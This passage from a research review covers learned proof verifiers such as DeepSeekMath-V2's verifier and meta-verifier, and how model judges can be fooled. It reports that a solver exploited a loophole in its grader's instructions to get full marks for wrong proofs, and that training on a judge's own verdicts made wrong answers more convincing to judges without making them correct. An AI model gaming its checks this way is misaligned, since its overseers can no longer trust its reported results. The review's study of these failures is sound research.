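DeepSeekMath-V2 replaces the missing checker with a learned one, trained first on experts' scores and later on models' judgments. In the last two training rounds, no person labelled the new proofs. The verifier analysed each proof many times, and copies of the meta-verifier voted on whether the flaws it reported were real. A proof with no confirmed flaw counted as correct. Shao and colleagues say these labels agreed well with expert judgment when they checked, but give no figures. If every copy misses the same kind of error, the procedure labels a bad proof as correct, and the next verifier learns from that label.

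Moshkov and colleagues found one such case. Of the 25 proofs their panel accepted in the audit, the outside jury gave 23 full marks, one 6 out of 7, and one zero. The proof that got zero relied on an invalid symmetry argument, and an explicit counterexample refutes its conclusion. It had received full marks in all 16 of the panel's judgments and in eight more from the general release. But the jury, like the Nemotron judges, overrated the proofs for both unsolved IMO problems. The researchers call this a "shared blind spot" in checking by models.

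Revision could make such errors harder to see. Dang and colleagues call a chain of revisions a "cognitive well" when it settles on a wrong proof that both the solver and the grader accept. They cite an earlier pipeline that used Gemini 2.5 Pro for both jobs, with no special training. On 28 of the 30 advanced ProofBench problems, the pipeline's own grader gave its solution full marks in five separate calls. A grader with a reference solution judged most of those solutions completely wrong. The solver had exploited a loophole in the grader's instructions, so a better-written prompt might have avoided some of these failures.

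They address this by separating a doubtful claim from the proof that depends on it. The model states the claim as a separate problem, and fresh copies that haven't seen the proof try to prove both the claim and its negation. If a copy proves the negation, the solver has a reason to abandon the approach, whereas a grader's complaint might only have led it to rephrase the argument. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the full pipeline scored 87.6% on the same problems for about $9 each. An automatic grader gave that score, so it isn't directly comparable with the 61.9% that experts gave DeepSeekMath-V2.

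Training against a model's judgments can have the same effect as revising against them. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a small Qwen3 model on school-level word problems, using its own verdicts as the reward. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, but only about 20% were right, both before and after training. Judges from other model families also accepted more of the wrong answers after training, and 55% of the wrong answers passed even when judges from three families had to agree. The judge's acceptance rate didn't become inflated when the reward came from an answer key, so using the judge's verdicts as the reward caused the inflation.

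This experiment is an extreme case. The model answered without written reasoning, which kept accuracy low and left many errors that training could make look correct. When the model reasoned first and was right about 84% of the time, the gap between acceptance and accuracy was only about nine points. Zhou's judges were also not trained on expert scores or retrained as the answers changed. Shao and colleagues did both with their verifier, which should make it harder to fool.

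Zhou found that a judge checking answers to word problems accepted about 1% of wrong answers, instead of 72%, when it had to commit to its own answer before using the one it was judging. This method works less well for proofs, because two valid proofs of a theorem can have no step in common, so a judge can't check one by comparing it with its own. A judge may even be less likely to notice a gap in the argument if it starts from the premise that the theorem is true.

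Independent tests also give reason for caution about proof graders. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) tested 20 leading models on expert-graded proofs, based on USA Mathematical Olympiad problems and containing deliberately inserted errors, and concluded that the models still fell short of expert-level agreement. A proof assistant such as Lean would come much closer to an oracle because it checks every step mechanically, but the model would have to write its proof in a formal language. *DeepSeekMath-V2* avoids this by working in ordinary mathematical prose.

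### Attempts outside mathematics

There is less evidence from other subjects. Li and colleagues trained a model that exceeded the gold-medal scores for the 2024 and 2025 International Physics Olympiads, but they didn't use DeepSeekMath-V2 to score its physics solutions in training. Their result shows that a model trained on proofs can also do well in physics, but it doesn't show that a proof verifier can judge physics solutions.

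In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) tested a trained verifier on science questions more directly. They observe that a model finds errors more easily when it can compare an attempt with a reference solution. They therefore have one copy of the model criticise attempts with the reference in view, and train another copy, the verifier, to produce similar criticism without it. After training, the verifier criticises an answer and the generator revises it, repeating until the verifier accepts the answer or a fixed number of rounds is reached.

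The test used chemistry, biology, physics and materials science questions that Qwen3-8B had rarely or never solved in earlier attempts. On the hardest set, its accuracy was 1.5% without a verifier, 2.1% with the untrained model checking itself, and 21.0% with the trained verifier. On a somewhat easier set, the figures were 11.5%, 11.4% and 42.4%. Checking by an untrained model therefore made almost no difference on these questions.

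The researchers could see why in mathematics, where the untrained verifier's scores kept rising over repeated rounds while accuracy stalled. At the same acceptance rate, answers accepted by the trained verifier were three to five times as likely to be right as those accepted by the untrained one. The researchers also tried a reward based on DeepSeekMath-V2's meta-verifier, using GPT-5.2 because they didn't have the original, but the reward had little effect. This was a weak test of the original design, since it used an 8-billion-parameter model and a substitute judge, but it is a reason not to assume that the meta-verifier will help everywhere.

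Wu and Raghunathan then took a model that ordinary RLVR had stopped improving and trained it as a generator, with the verifier's criticism available between attempts. The reward still came from an answer key. On hard mathematics problems, the model's first-attempt accuracy without the verifier rose from 36.7% to 47.7%, while further ordinary RLVR produced no gain. Song and colleagues also found, in some of their experiments, that feedback during training improved a model's unaided work.

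These experiments score only final answers, so they show that criticism leads to more right answers but not whether those answers are better justified. The verifier also needed reference solutions during training. Extending the method to open-ended research would require another source of reliable criticism, such as the expert scores that Shao and colleagues used to train their first verifier.
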